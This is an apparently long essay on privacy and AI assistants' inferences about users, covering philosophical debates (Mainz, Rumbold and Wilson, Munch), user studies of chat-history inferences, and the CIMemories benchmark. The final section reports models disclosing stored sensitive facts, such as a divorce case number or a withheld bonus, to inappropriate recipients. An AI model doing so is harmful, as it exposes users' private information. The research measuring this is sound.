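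Prégent's objection applies to some of an assistant's information flows more than others. Employers, insurers and doctors already have norms about health information, and these cover much of what could go wrong after an inference leaves the assistant. No comparable norms exist for what the assistant itself may infer. One could argue by analogy with a tactful secretary, who might guess that Hanna sleeps badly but would not open a file on it. Prégent criticises this kind of borrowing, since a secretary, unlike an assistant, forgets things and works for one employer.

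### The theory in language-model research

AI researchers have eagerly adopted contextual integrity, and several have used it to build tests of language models. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, compared nine such works with four tenets of the theory.

| Tenet | Works that met it | What the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 of 9 | Measured leaks of sensitive data, data minimisation or compliance with rules |
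| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 of 9 | Used laws or people's stated preferences as stand-ins for norms |
| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 of 9 | Left some or all of them out |
| An ethical test decides whether norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 | Left legitimacy aside, or took it for granted |

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu explain why neither laws nor preferences can substitute for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Patients may dislike it when doctors report certain diseases to the authorities, but the practice serves the purposes of health care. They also found that researchers often use "context" to mean the task at hand, such as planning a trip, whereas in the theory it means a whole social domain with its own values. Another shortcut they mention is treating the AI agent as a sender without giving it a role, which was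 also missing in Hanna's case.

Some of these shortcuts matter especially for inference. One of the nine works judges a flow by whether it reveals private items such as names and places. By that measure, an assistant that shared a user's tastes in drinks, soap and clothes would leak nothing, even if the recipient could infer from them that she was pregnant.

The standard is demanding. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend that academics, government and industry deliberate to establish norms, but a developer needs an answer for every message an assistant handles. Surveys are a cruder method, though they already have a place in work on the theory. Nissenbaum cites two large survey studies as evidence that people pay attention to all five parameters. One of the works that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticize for omitting parameters took its question format from a study Nissenbaum co-wrote, which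 openly simplified the theory to keep the questions readable.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say the nine works are not obsolete. They ask researchers to claim less, and to describe their work as inspired by the theory when they measured compliance or user preference. A high score on such a test is evidence that a model can predict what a statute or a group of respondents would allow, but not that the information flow they allow is legitimate.

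## Can an inference from freely shared information violate privacy?

Nissenbaum rejects the premise that a company does not compromise anyone's privacy when it infers something new from data it lawfully holds. Mainz (2022) defends a version of that premise in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. Under his *Inference Principle*, someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything she wants from it without violating anyone's moral, as opposed to legal, right to privacy.

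In one of Mainz's examples, Smith tells Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis at home, and sends pictures. Tom, a doctor, knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, so he concludes that Smith does. Smith is unaware of the connection and may not want Tom to know about his kidneys. Mainz thinks Tom has still not violated Smith's right to privacy.

In a second example, a computer makes the inference. Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public databases and discovers that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He has the computer calculate how likely Jones is to do so. Jones does vote Republican and would rather Tim didn't know. Mainz finds no privacy violation here either, because Jones chose to talk about the truck and Tim gathered the rest of the data legitimately.

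### The argument for the Inference Principle

The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever draws the inference obtained the starting information legitimately.
2. Drawing a correct inference from that information is a legitimate step.
3. If a starting point is unobjectionable, and so is every step from it, the result is unobjectionable too.

The third premise resembles Robert Nozick's 1974 theory of property. Nozick held that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just distribution through just steps, so nobody can judge it without knowing its history. Similarly, whether Tim did anything wrong depends on how he found out Jones's vote, so Jones's wish to keep it secret does not settle the question.

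Critics of Nozick point out that much property has an unjust history, and Nozick accepted that such injustices call for redress. Mainz is likewise willing to concede that companies and governments obtained much of their personal data illegitimately, and that their inferences from it are therefore illegitimate. His principle justifies a company's inferences only if the company obtained the data legitimately.

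Mainz supports the second premise by arguing that merely having a thought violates nobody's rights. A man with racist thoughts may violate rights when he discriminates, but not before. Mainz cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote in 1975 that nobody violates another person's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". If Tom is allowed to know about Smith's kidneys and did nothing wrong to find out, it is hard to say where the violation occurred. Mainz adds that even readers who think thoughts can be wrongful could accept the truck example, since Tim's computer made the inference and Tim only read the result.

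Mainz also makes the stronger claim that a person who voluntarily gives up her right to privacy over some information also gives it up over anything inferred from that information. This is less convincing for predictions, because owning a truck does not logically imply voting Republican. Tim needed data about thousands of other people to connect the two. On Mainz's view, how much Jones gives up by talking about his truck depends partly on how good Tim's software is. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, discuss the extreme presumption that AI can infer "everything from everything". If that were so, Mainz's claim would mean that anyone who shared a single fact gave up her right to privacy over all the others.

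### What people intend to make public

In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar. It alerted users when someone they followed on Twitter posted messages that suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. The app scanned these messages without the knowledge or consent of the people who wrote them. Samaritans said that because the messages were public, "user privacy is not an issue". Many Twitter users disagreed, and the charity withdrew the app for good nine days after launch.

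Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, trace the charity's reasoning to Thomson, who held that people can waive their right to privacy by accident, for instance by leaving a private picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that people can only waive a right on purpose. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in her car has not given the car away. If neighbours argue so loudly that you cannot help hearing them, your duty not to hear is "defunct", meaning impossible to fulfil, but you can still avoid listening closely and keep what you heard to yourself.

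Rumbold and Wilson apply the same rule to inference, so that the right to privacy covers facts a person did not know others could infer from what she published, if she would otherwise have kept them private. In their example, a famous actress posts her DNA online to promote genetic research, unaware that experts can see from it that she has a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. According to Rumbold and Wilson, he violates her right to privacy even though she published the DNA on purpose.

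Under this rule, if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her disorder from her stories, he would infringe her right merely by making the effort to deduce it. Rumbold and Wilson accept this awkward consequence but soften it. People have no duty to avoid conclusions they cannot help drawing. An infringement can also be justified, for example when someone tells his family that his sister has lost her job so that they can support her. And the duty covers only facts that one has reason to think the person wants to keep private. By this test, researchers may look for signs of flu in public tweets, because flu carries no stigma, but not for signs of suicidal thoughts.

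Mainz replies that if giving consent is an act of communication, as some philosophers hold, then people can communicate it without meaning to, so a waiver need not be intentional. He also argues that the duty would be absurdly demanding. If Tim already knew how trucks and votes correlate, and knew that he could not help drawing the conclusion about Jones, he would have to look away when Jones drives home and put his fingers in his ears when Jones talks about the truck. If he lacked only the logical skill, he would have to avoid taking a logic course. Rumbold and Wilson could answer that a duty this burdensome lapses, but Mainz thinks such an important duty should require at least some effort before it lapses.

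The reply about demandingness is good when applied to people, who cannot choose what to conclude from what they see, but much weaker when applied to a company that decides which analyses its software runs.

Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that people can lose a right to privacy through carelessness. This happens when a person should have known of a fairly substantial risk, she failed to take reasonable precautions, and continuing to respect the right would unduly burden others. Annabel probably loses her right under this test. But Hanin holds that giving up privacy over some facts does not mean giving it up over everything they imply, especially when the implications are sensitive and hard to predict.

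Hanna told her assistant about a "rough night" when she wanted a meeting moved. Under Hanin's test, she would keep her right because she had little reason to expect a medical conclusion from that remark, and discarding one would place almost no burden on the company.

Hanin also objects that Rumbold and Wilson's test of what others could reasonably expect is unfair to minorities. In their example, an English villager receives a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down and has no idea that she considers it private. On their account, he does not violate her right to privacy if he shares it. An assistant that relied on majority opinion about what is sensitive would repeat this unfairness for every user with an unusual religion or history. It could ask users what they consider private, but asking about a particular illness would reveal its guess.

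### Reasoning compared with an X-ray device

Most people would agree that pointing an X-ray device at someone's private safe violates their privacy. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) argues that we have no principled reason to treat a statistical inference differently. He means inferences of the form "most Fs are Gs; this person is an F; so she is probably a G". Seeing what is in the safe can justify outright belief, whereas such an inference can justify a high credence (degree of confidence) but perhaps not belief.

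Munch asks whether this difference affects people's reasons for objecting to the X-ray. One reason is that someone may abuse the information, and another is that the owner loses control over how she presents herself. Both reasons can apply even when the observer isn't certain. An employer who is 90% sure that an applicant is ill can reject her as easily as one who has read her medical file. Munch therefore thinks there is also "credal privacy", an interest in what others consider probable about us.

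This *symmetry thesis* compares pieces of evidence of roughly equal strength, so it gives no reason to equate a weak prediction with an X-ray. It also leaves open which inferences violate privacy, because that depends on what makes a privacy violation wrong. Mainz does not attempt a full answer to the thesis. He suggests that his principle explains why people often object to X-rays but not to statistics, since the statistician started from information he was entitled to have. But this explanation assumes that inference from such information is harmless, which Munch disputes.

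Credences also expose a gap in the Inference Principle, which Mainz defends only for correct inferences. He finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone could violate her right to privacy. Most theorists hold the underlying view that only true beliefs can diminish privacy, according to *Can Privacy Be Diminished by Falsehoods?* (2025). In the earlier medical test example, the system flagged 1,140 users, of whom 160 had the condition. On the majority view, only those 160 could have lost any privacy, although the company treated everyone it flagged the same way and could not tell who had the condition. If the company instead stores "has a 14% chance of the condition", the estimate is correct for all 1,140. Munch asks whether accurate probabilities about a false conclusion reduce privacy, but he does not settle the question.

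Munch goes further elsewhere in the dissertation, arguing that privacy may sometimes require people to suspend judgement about one another's private affairs. He acknowledges that this depends on contested claims about belief, including that people have enough direct control over what they believe to have such a duty. He says that someone who agrees with Thomson could take the argument as evidence against the argument's assumptions.

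Philosophers also debate the broader question of whether a belief can wrong someone. Marušić and White (2018) argue in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* that it can, noting that people care a great deal about how others think of them and often feel wronged by those thoughts. Enoch and Spectre reject this view in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, though they begin with a case that makes it tempting. A man has been sober for several months. At a reception, a colleague spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home his partner smells it and believes he is drinking again. The belief itself hurts him, whatever his partner says or does.

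An assistant could easily make the same mistake if its user bought wine for guests. But much of the hurt in the original case arises because the man wants his partner's trust. Few people want a program's trust in that way, so a user is more likely to object to what the assistant does with its conclusion.

### Four things an assistant can do

In Annabel's case, Brian performs two acts. He works out her disorder, then tells the newspapers about it. Rumbold and Wilson appeal to the feeling that he wrongs her by publicising it, but that feeling is poor evidence that he had already wronged her by working it out. For an assistant, it helps to separate four acts.

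| Act | Example with Hanna | Mainz | Rumbold and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a conclusion | The assistant infers a possible sleep disorder from "rough night again" | No violation, if it obtained the remark legitimately and the conclusion is correct | An infringement, if there is reason to think she wants the fact kept private |
| Writing it down | It saves the conclusion for later sessions | Not treated as a separate act | Not treated as a separate act |
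| Acting on it | It offers her afternoon meetings, or shows her advertisements for sleeping pills | May be wrong, but for reasons other than the inference | Her own interests may justify it |
| Passing it on | It mentions the disorder to a hotel | Outside the principle, which covers only making inferences | A further duty, which may be stricter |

**Drawing a conclusion.** A company has no private mind to intrude on, and it can choose not to run an analysis of Hanna's health, just as Samaritans could choose not to run Radar. The defence of private thought is persuasive for people, because a duty not to think something would be intrusive and often impossible to obey. Even Hanin, who believes in privacy rights over inferences, says that such a duty goes too far.

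An assistant cannot prevent every inference, though. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found that language models encoded users' likely ethnicity after questions about food and hobbies, without being instructed to. To the extent that such inferences are unavoidable, the duty to prevent them is defunct in Rumbold and Wilson's sense. This exception does not cover a system that deliberately generates propositions about its user, like the General User Model.

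Tom's thought about Smith's kidneys is available only to Tom, and he may forget it. A company that records an inference can search for it, copy it, hand it to a court or sell it with the business. Mainz's argument that a thought violates no rights does not support keeping such a record. Tom could also write his thought in a diary, which seems harmless, but a diary mostly helps one person think. An assistant's memory exists so that software can use the conclusion again, perhaps in a task where the user would not expect it.

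*Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* similarly contrasts a phone number buried in an archive with a constantly updated profile that combines contact details, social connections and location. The profile is more dangerous because it lets a stranger learn about the person with very little effort.

Even a record that nobody reads may be objectionable. On one common account, reading someone's diary diminishes her privacy because the reader learns facts about her. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, argues that the US National Security Agency (NSA) might have violated people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy in this sense. His dissertation offers one explanation, which is that an act that does no harm by itself can be wrong because of its purpose. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he gives the example of buying rat poison in order to kill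 one's wife. By the same reasoning, it is wrong for a company to store guesses about people's health in order to sell them to insurers, even before any insurer sees them.

Mainz accepts that a company may act wrongly on a legitimate inference, for instance by using a guess about people's politics to manipulate their votes, but he would not call this a violation of privacy. In Hanna's case, the purpose of acting on the inference matters more than whether the act is called a privacy violation. An afternoon slot serves the interest she had in mind when she wrote, and Rumbold and Wilson could allow it even if they counted the inference as an infringement. But advertisements for sleeping pills would exploit a possible illness for someone else's profit.

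When Smith told Tom about his dialysis, he waived his right to privacy with regard to Tom but not his employer. Even Mainz's stronger claim about waivers would therefore not justify Tom telling the employer about the dialysis or the kidneys. Annabel published her DNA to everyone, whereas conversations with an assistant are much more like Smith's phone call.

### Information given for one task

Mainz leaves open what makes obtaining information legitimate, so his first premise could turn out to be demanding. Rumbold and Wilson suggest how in a footnote. A man going on holiday gives his neighbour a key so he can water the flowers in the back garden, which also has a swimming pool. If the neighbour swims in the pool against the owner's wishes, he violates the owner's property rights, even though he got the key honestly.

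If permission to use information has similar limits, Hanna's company had permission to use her remark to move a meeting but not to assess her health. A defender of the Inference Principle could object that a swimmer uses something the owner never lent him, whereas someone who draws an inference uses only what he has already been told. Suppose the neighbour notices a wheelchair ramp while watering the flowers and concludes that someone in the household is disabled. He has hardly abused the key, though he would have if he had come back to search the garden for signs of illness. An assistant that goes through a year of calendar requests to estimate its user's health is more like the neighbour who comes back to search.

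Mainz concedes that deception might make a difference. Suppose Tom had asked Smith about dialysis, knowing that the answer would reveal something Smith would not want him to find out, and that Smith did not realise this. Tom might then have obtained the information illegitimately, and the principle would not apply. Munch lists a similar act among those that can violate privacy, in which a man hides in the shrubbery of a public park to overhear someone who believes he is not there. A chatbot whose makers write friendly questions to learn more than users realise fits Mainz's concession well.

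Hanna's case is less clear, because she mentioned her night without being asked. Still, the company knows far better than she does what such remarks reveal, and it can guess that many users would object. Mainz notes that many people now know companies draw inferences from what they share online, and he thinks they should sometimes have been more careful. But a user can know this in general without realizing that her taste in soap and clothes may suggest a pregnancy. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* likewise identifies the problem as a model's ability to make sensitive inferences that users cannot reasonably foresee or control.

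The third premise, about unobjectionable steps, also becomes harder to apply when an assistant combines many small facts. Rumbold and Wilson describe a program called Creepy, which collected the locations attached to a person's public photographs and tweets. A single location revealed little, but a map of them all showed where the person lived, worked and spent her free time, which a stalker would want to know. Mainz could reply that collecting the locations for that purpose was not an innocent step. He acknowledges that, on some accounts of privacy, a step can be illegitimate because of its consequences. On those accounts, we can't judge whether the steps were innocent without considering their consequences, so knowing how a conclusion was reached is not enough to show that it respects privacy.

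### Where the two sides still disagree

Distinguishing between drawing a conclusion and using it removes much of the conflict over assistants. Mainz's principle permits a company to draw conclusions, but he can join the principle's critics in objecting to what the company then does with them. The two sides still disagree about a conclusion that the assistant draws and immediately discards. Rumbold and Wilson would count it as an infringement if the company had reason to think the user wanted the fact kept private, and Mainz would not. This disagreement matters little in practice, because nobody learns the conclusion and no later task can use it.

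The disagreement about storage has larger consequences. If a stored inference is objectionable only because someone may abuse it, a company could meet the objection with strong encryption and a short retention period. Rumbold and Wilson start from the view that people should have reasonable control over how they present themselves. On that view, keeping even a perfectly secure file on Hanna's sleep could wrong her, since she never chose to present herself to her assistant as a patient.

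Mainz and his critics also have not settled how far the purpose of a disclosure limits its use. The answer determines how much the Inference Principle permits in practice. If a user permits an assistant to use what she shares only for the task at hand, Mainz can keep his principle and still conclude that the assistant may not build a health profile from her requests to move meetings.

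## Which inferences do users accept?

Mainz and his critics test their principles on invented people, such as Tom the doctor and Annabel at the party. Researchers can also show real people inferences about themselves and ask what they think. They have done this for more than a decade with the interest profiles that Google, Facebook and web trackers compile for advertising. According to Monteiro and colleagues' summary of that work, people were often surprised by their profiles and found them both useful and creepy. Few researchers had done the same with the inferences a chatbot can draw from private conversations.

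### The Reflective Layer

Monteiro and colleagues recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that adapts the General User Model to chat histories. Each participant uploaded an export of their conversations. The tool used up to 100 of the most recent conversations and up to four of the participant's messages from each. It took these messages from the beginning, where people usually explain what they want, and the end, where they usually explain how it turned out.

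A small language model extracted factual observations from these messages and linked each one to its source message. A stronger model then turned the observations into inferences. Participants could follow the links from an inference back to their own words. On average, the models produced 554 observations and 411 inferences from 208 messages, or about two inferences per message.

Participants could not rate 411 inferences in a 90-minute session, so they rated a selection. They first browsed for about 15 minutes and picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories: identity (which included health), personality and values, interests, habits, relationships, and goals. The tool then added the most sensitive inference in each category that the participant had not picked. The stronger model estimated sensitivity from the type of information, its social context, whether the user would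 expect the inference, and what harm its disclosure could do. This gave 215 inferences in total, twelve for each participant except one, who had eleven.

The 215 inferences are about 3% of those the tool produced, and they lean towards striking and sensitive ones. The averages below therefore do not describe the typical inference, which was probably more ordinary.

### Comfort, surprise and error

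On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I am comfortable with the system having made this inference about me." Comfort averaged 3.97. When asked how they felt after seeing the inferences, they rated "interested" at 4.33 and "afraid" at 1.72. One participant said the tool was almost like a journal, because it showed patterns he would not have noticed by rereading his chats.

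Still, 14 of the 18 participants rated their comfort with at least one inference at 1 or 2. One woman read an inference about her perseverance under strain, based on chats about caregiving and heavy coursework. It reminded her of a hard time, and she was startled by how much she had told OpenAI.

People were much less comfortable with inferences that surprised them. The 82 inferences they found least intrusive and least surprising had an average comfort of 4.82, compared with 3.17 for 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising and 1.74 for 23 that were both intrusive and surprising. People objected to the surprising inferences more because of how the system could have reached them than because of their content. "Oh, my God, it knows," said a participant whom the tool had described as possibly socially isolated. She did not dispute the inference, but she had not expected anyone to reach it from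 her earlier chats. Fifteen of the 18 participants voiced a concern like this.

Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences accurate. They judged 23 of those 166 (14%) not useful for the system to know, and gave three main reasons:

- **Wrong context** (12 participants). One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or feelings.
- **No need** (9 participants). Another agreed with an inference about how she plans things but could not see why a system would want to know it.
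- **Sensitivity** (5 participants). Examples were an inference about legal records that touched on gender identity, and one that revealed unpublished research.

Errors also made participants uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about him. It gave a second person someone else's name and inferred a habit from a third person's single request. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 (9%) of the 166 accurate inferences, but with at least 22 (45%) of the other 49. They may have given some of those low ratings simply because they disagreed with the inference.

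Most participants also cared whether a use matched their reason for typing something. One had brainstormed for a course called Acting for Business, and the tool concluded that he was interested in acting. Others found inferences based on class assignments, or on messages from someone who shared their account. They had supplied the text for a task and did not see it as a basis for lasting claims about themselves. These users favoured a fairly strict limit on using a disclosure beyond its original purpose, a question that Mainz leaves open.

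### The platform, advertisers and other tools

Participants also rated how comfortable they were with three uses of each inference.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers show relevant advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Third-party tools personalise actions they take for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

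Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return, but had no such arrangement with the other parties. Even the nine people with the strongest general privacy concerns rated the platform's use at 3.56. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition or trouble managing time. People wanted to approve each action that a tool took for them.

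The figure for third-party tools is the least certain of the three. About half the participants found third-party tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising, one asked during the survey what the term meant, and participants gave 137 of the 215 inferences the same rating for both uses.

The questions also pair each recipient with only one purpose, as Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge. Participants did not rate the platform's own use of an inference for advertising, so the 3.75 rating is not evidence that users accept the conversation-based advertisements OpenAI has introduced. There is some reason to expect that they would not. Participants were more comfortable with the platform using an inference when they thought it was useful for the system to know, but usefulness had no such effect on their comfort with advertisers using it.

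Participants wanted a way to correct or withdraw wrong inferences. One wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." When an inference was accurate, they often preferred to let the system keep it but limit who could use it and for what. Some wanted information from a single task to expire when the task ended. Relationships were the most guarded category on average, but ratings varied so widely within each category that banning inferences by category would suit few participants.

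The sample was small, and the participants were young and very familiar with AI, with a self-rated familiarity of 4.3 out of 5. This was partly unavoidable because the tool needs a long chat history, which people who dislike chatbots don't have. The inferences came from the researchers' software, so they show what a language model could conclude from a chat history, not what ChatGPT had concluded.

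### Three hundred ChatGPT users and 9,000 judgements

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge short invented scenarios in which someone had obtained their ChatGPT conversations. The study randomly varied the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymised and whether personal identifiers had been removed. Each person judged 30 scenarios on scales from 0 to 100.

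The average score for appropriateness was 38, below the neutral point of 50. Not telling users lowered it by about 4 points, leaving identifiers in by 2 and skipping anonymisation by 1.4. Recipient, purpose, topic and country made no detectable difference. Respondents were no happier with a hospital than with an insurer, or with research on AI risks than with personalised advertising. Telling people without asking for their consent scored within half a point of asking in advance, although Tran and colleagues stress the importance of asking. Even when a hospital received the conversations to improve people's experience with AI, and users had been asked for consent and the data anonymised and stripped of identifiers, the estimated score was only 41.

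This seems to contradict the 18 interviewees, for whom the recipient mattered more than anything else. But every recipient in the vignettes received conversations that someone had passed on, while the interviewees compared outsiders with the platform they were already using. Both results fit a simple norm that what people tell a chatbot should stay on that platform. People reading 30 nearly identical paragraphs may also have stopped noticing some details. The vignettes are only indirect evidence about inferences because they concern the sharing of conversations.

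The survey also asked what people would share with a chatbot in exchange for more personalized answers. Willingness averaged 63 for chat history, 35 for search history, 21 for access to their device and 17 for email. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 25. An assistant like Hanna's, which handles meetings and bookings, needs much of the data these respondents were reluctant to share. Respondents were less guarded in practice. Although 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness and 35% about their finances.

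### What disabled users choose to disclose

Some people need to disclose a sensitive attribute to get useful help. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell AI assistants and why.

Many participants disclosed a need but not the diagnosis behind it. One asked for wheelchair-accessible outings without naming the condition. Another, who is blind, told the assistant only how to present information, for instance by mentioning a screen reader, and reasoned that this "doesn't really tell the AI much about me personally". But most people who use a screen reader are blind or have low vision, so the instruction reveals nearly everything that leaving out the diagnosis was meant to withhold. Two participants had noticed such inferences. One had never directly told ChatGPT about being blind and thought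 it had "picked up on it from all my content".

Participants disagreed about whether they would rather confide in a machine or a person. Six found it easier to confide in the assistant because it does not judge them, or because it does not cancel the ride, as drivers had done to one blind passenger. Three told the assistant less than they told someone they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that keeps the data. Taheri and colleagues argue that the two groups applied similar norms to different recipients. They cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% preferred an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

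Seven of the 12 participants welcomed the assistant's memory because it spared them from explaining themselves again, which matters a lot to someone who types slowly. They objected when the assistant brought up a stored fact where it wasn't relevant. For example, one participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning, and the assistant now ends every suggestion to drink water with a reminder to have them loosen the bottle cap. Two people judged such reminders by their relevance, and one also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing something up. Of eight people who discussed a control for marking each message as one to remember or forget, four declined it, including one who couldn't predict when a fact would matter.

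These participants were unusually experienced with technology, and nine of the 12 were white. They also described what they remembered noticing, so the interviews could not capture inferences the assistants made without revealing them.

### Larger samples and other countries

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large version of the chat-history study, but it used phone data. In it, 465 Americans installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photographs. Language models produced five inferences about each person, selected to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants rated 49% of them accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate. One inference was that the user had ADHD and took a particular drug for it. Before and after seeing the inferences, participants rated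 how comfortable they would be giving a social media company the same kinds of data, and their ratings changed significantly. About half of the eligible people declined to take part, although those who did take part scored about as high on privacy concern as people in earlier studies.

Preferences about an assistant's access vary by person and by task. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues in which 203 American adults set permissions for an imaginary assistant in 2049. The same person would approve the use of location data for one app and refuse it for another, and participants all agreed on few requests.

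There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it is less direct. In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, Warin, Tang and colleagues asked 944 people in Germany and Singapore what a smart speaker should say aloud in front of different people. Participants in Germany were generally less willing than those in Singapore to let it disclose information, especially when the scenario had them telling a white lie, such as claiming other plans to avoid an invitation. In both countries, the situation predicted answers better than age or general attitudes to privacy did. People would let the speaker say more in front of a close friend than a distant one, but closeness to a boss made no such difference.

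*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which has the largest non-Western sample, measured behavior rather than acceptance. It found personal health information in about 21% of conversations in donated ChatGPT histories from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The researchers link this to scarce doctors and high fees. If they are right, the disclosures are poor evidence that people are content with how ChatGPT uses them. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), which drew mostly on young students, leaves cultural differences to later research. None of these studies asked people outside the United States to rate inferences about themselves.

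### Does acceptance make an inference legitimate?

Under the theory of contextual integrity, users' acceptance of an inference is evidence of a norm but does not make that norm legitimate. The evidence is weaker than usual for assistants, because in daily life people rarely see the inferences they are assumed to have accepted.

The 18 participants judged a dozen inferences with the source messages in front of them, which is much more help than ordinary users get. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that when the researchers tried ChatGPT themselves, its "memory updated" notice did not appear every time it saved something. One of the disabled interviewees learned only during the interview that assistants have memory. People cannot object to an inference they have not imagined, and the change in the phone users' answers suggests that what people say before seeing an inference poorly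 predicts what they will think afterward.

Users may also accept an inference because they are used to it. Participants rated their comfort 1.4 points higher for intrusive inferences they expected than for intrusive ones that surprised them. These were different inferences, so the gap does not prove that familiarity alone would raise comfort. If it would, a company could make its users more comfortable just by making intrusive inferences until nobody was surprised, which is how Diamantis fears that companies shift customs. Monteiro and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people worried less after looking at a privacy dashboard. Those people may have learned that the company knew less than they feared, or they may have become used to what it knew. A comfort rating does not distinguish between these explanations.

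Some of what looks like acceptance is resignation. A participant in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), in which 14 people reviewed their own ChatGPT memories, said, "I will not stop them collecting my information." The user with the bottle cap has given up correcting the assistant and scrolls past the line. Warin and colleagues cite research in which people grew less concerned about smart speakers and came to see misuse of their data as an unavoidable part of using them. Refusing is also easier for some people than for others. A blind interviewee who tells assistants very little mentioned having a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service to rely on instead.

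Users cannot accept an inference on behalf of someone else. Of the inferences from people's phones, 24% concerned the user "or someone close to them", and 10% concerned a relative or partner. Even if a woman is happy for an assistant to infer her sister's pregnancy from a calendar entry, her sister might mind.

Discomfort does not prove that a user was wronged, either. The woman whom the tool reminded of her caregiving was upset by a painful memory. The people Monteiro and colleagues studied, however, liked AI, used it often and had agreed to upload their conversations, so their general comfort may not extend to others. Their objections are more likely to apply widely, since a more cautious public would probably rate advertisers' use of such inferences no higher than the 2.58 out of 5 these participants gave it.

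## What happens when inferences are carried from one task to another?

Participants in these studies judged one inference and one kind of recipient at a time, but an assistant in daily use keeps a single user model and uses it for every task. Hanna's assistant books her hotels, writes to her clients and answers her questions about a rash. She mentioned her rough night to get a meeting moved, and the assistant can now draw on that remark whenever it writes to a hotel, an insurer or her manager.

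Nobody chose most of these flows of information between tasks. An assistant with 150 stored facts and 45 kinds of task can pair a fact with a task in 6,750 ways. If Hanna supplied each fact with one task in mind, she considered only 150 of those pairs.

Many products allow all the other pairs by default. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, point out that these products often insert stored memories into the conversation as one flat list, whatever the user has asked for. The model must then decide for each message which items belong in its reply. To measure how often models get this wrong, researchers first looked for facts that a reply states outright, and have only recently begun to look for facts that it implies.

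### Necessary for one task, inappropriate for another

A salary belongs in a loan application but not in a message to a landlord about a broken boiler. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this distinction, using ten invented users with about 147 facts each. The facts cover finance, health, housing, legal affairs, relationships and other domains, and many follow from events in the user's life, such as an affair or a promotion. Each user has about 46 tasks, each with a recipient such as a loan officer or an emergency room.

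GPT-5 then labelled each fact for each task as necessary or inappropriate to share, playing three types of people from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: "fundamentalists", who distrust organisations that ask for personal data, "pragmatists", who weigh the benefits, and the "unconcerned". It gave ten judgements in each role, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only when all of them agreed. On average, this left 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones per task, and the test excludes the remaining 56 or so.

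The model under test receives all of a user's memories and writes the message. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, lists the facts that the message reveals. *Completeness* is the average share of necessary facts that the message includes. The *violation rate* is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate.

| Model | Violation rate over five runs | Completeness |
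|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These models are out of date, but the kinds of mistake they made are instructive. GPT-5 and Qwen-3 wrote messages that disclosed a divorce case number to a human resources coordinator and the size of a withheld bonus to an emergency room. In other cases the model chose the right subject but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts and 14% of the unnecessary ones.

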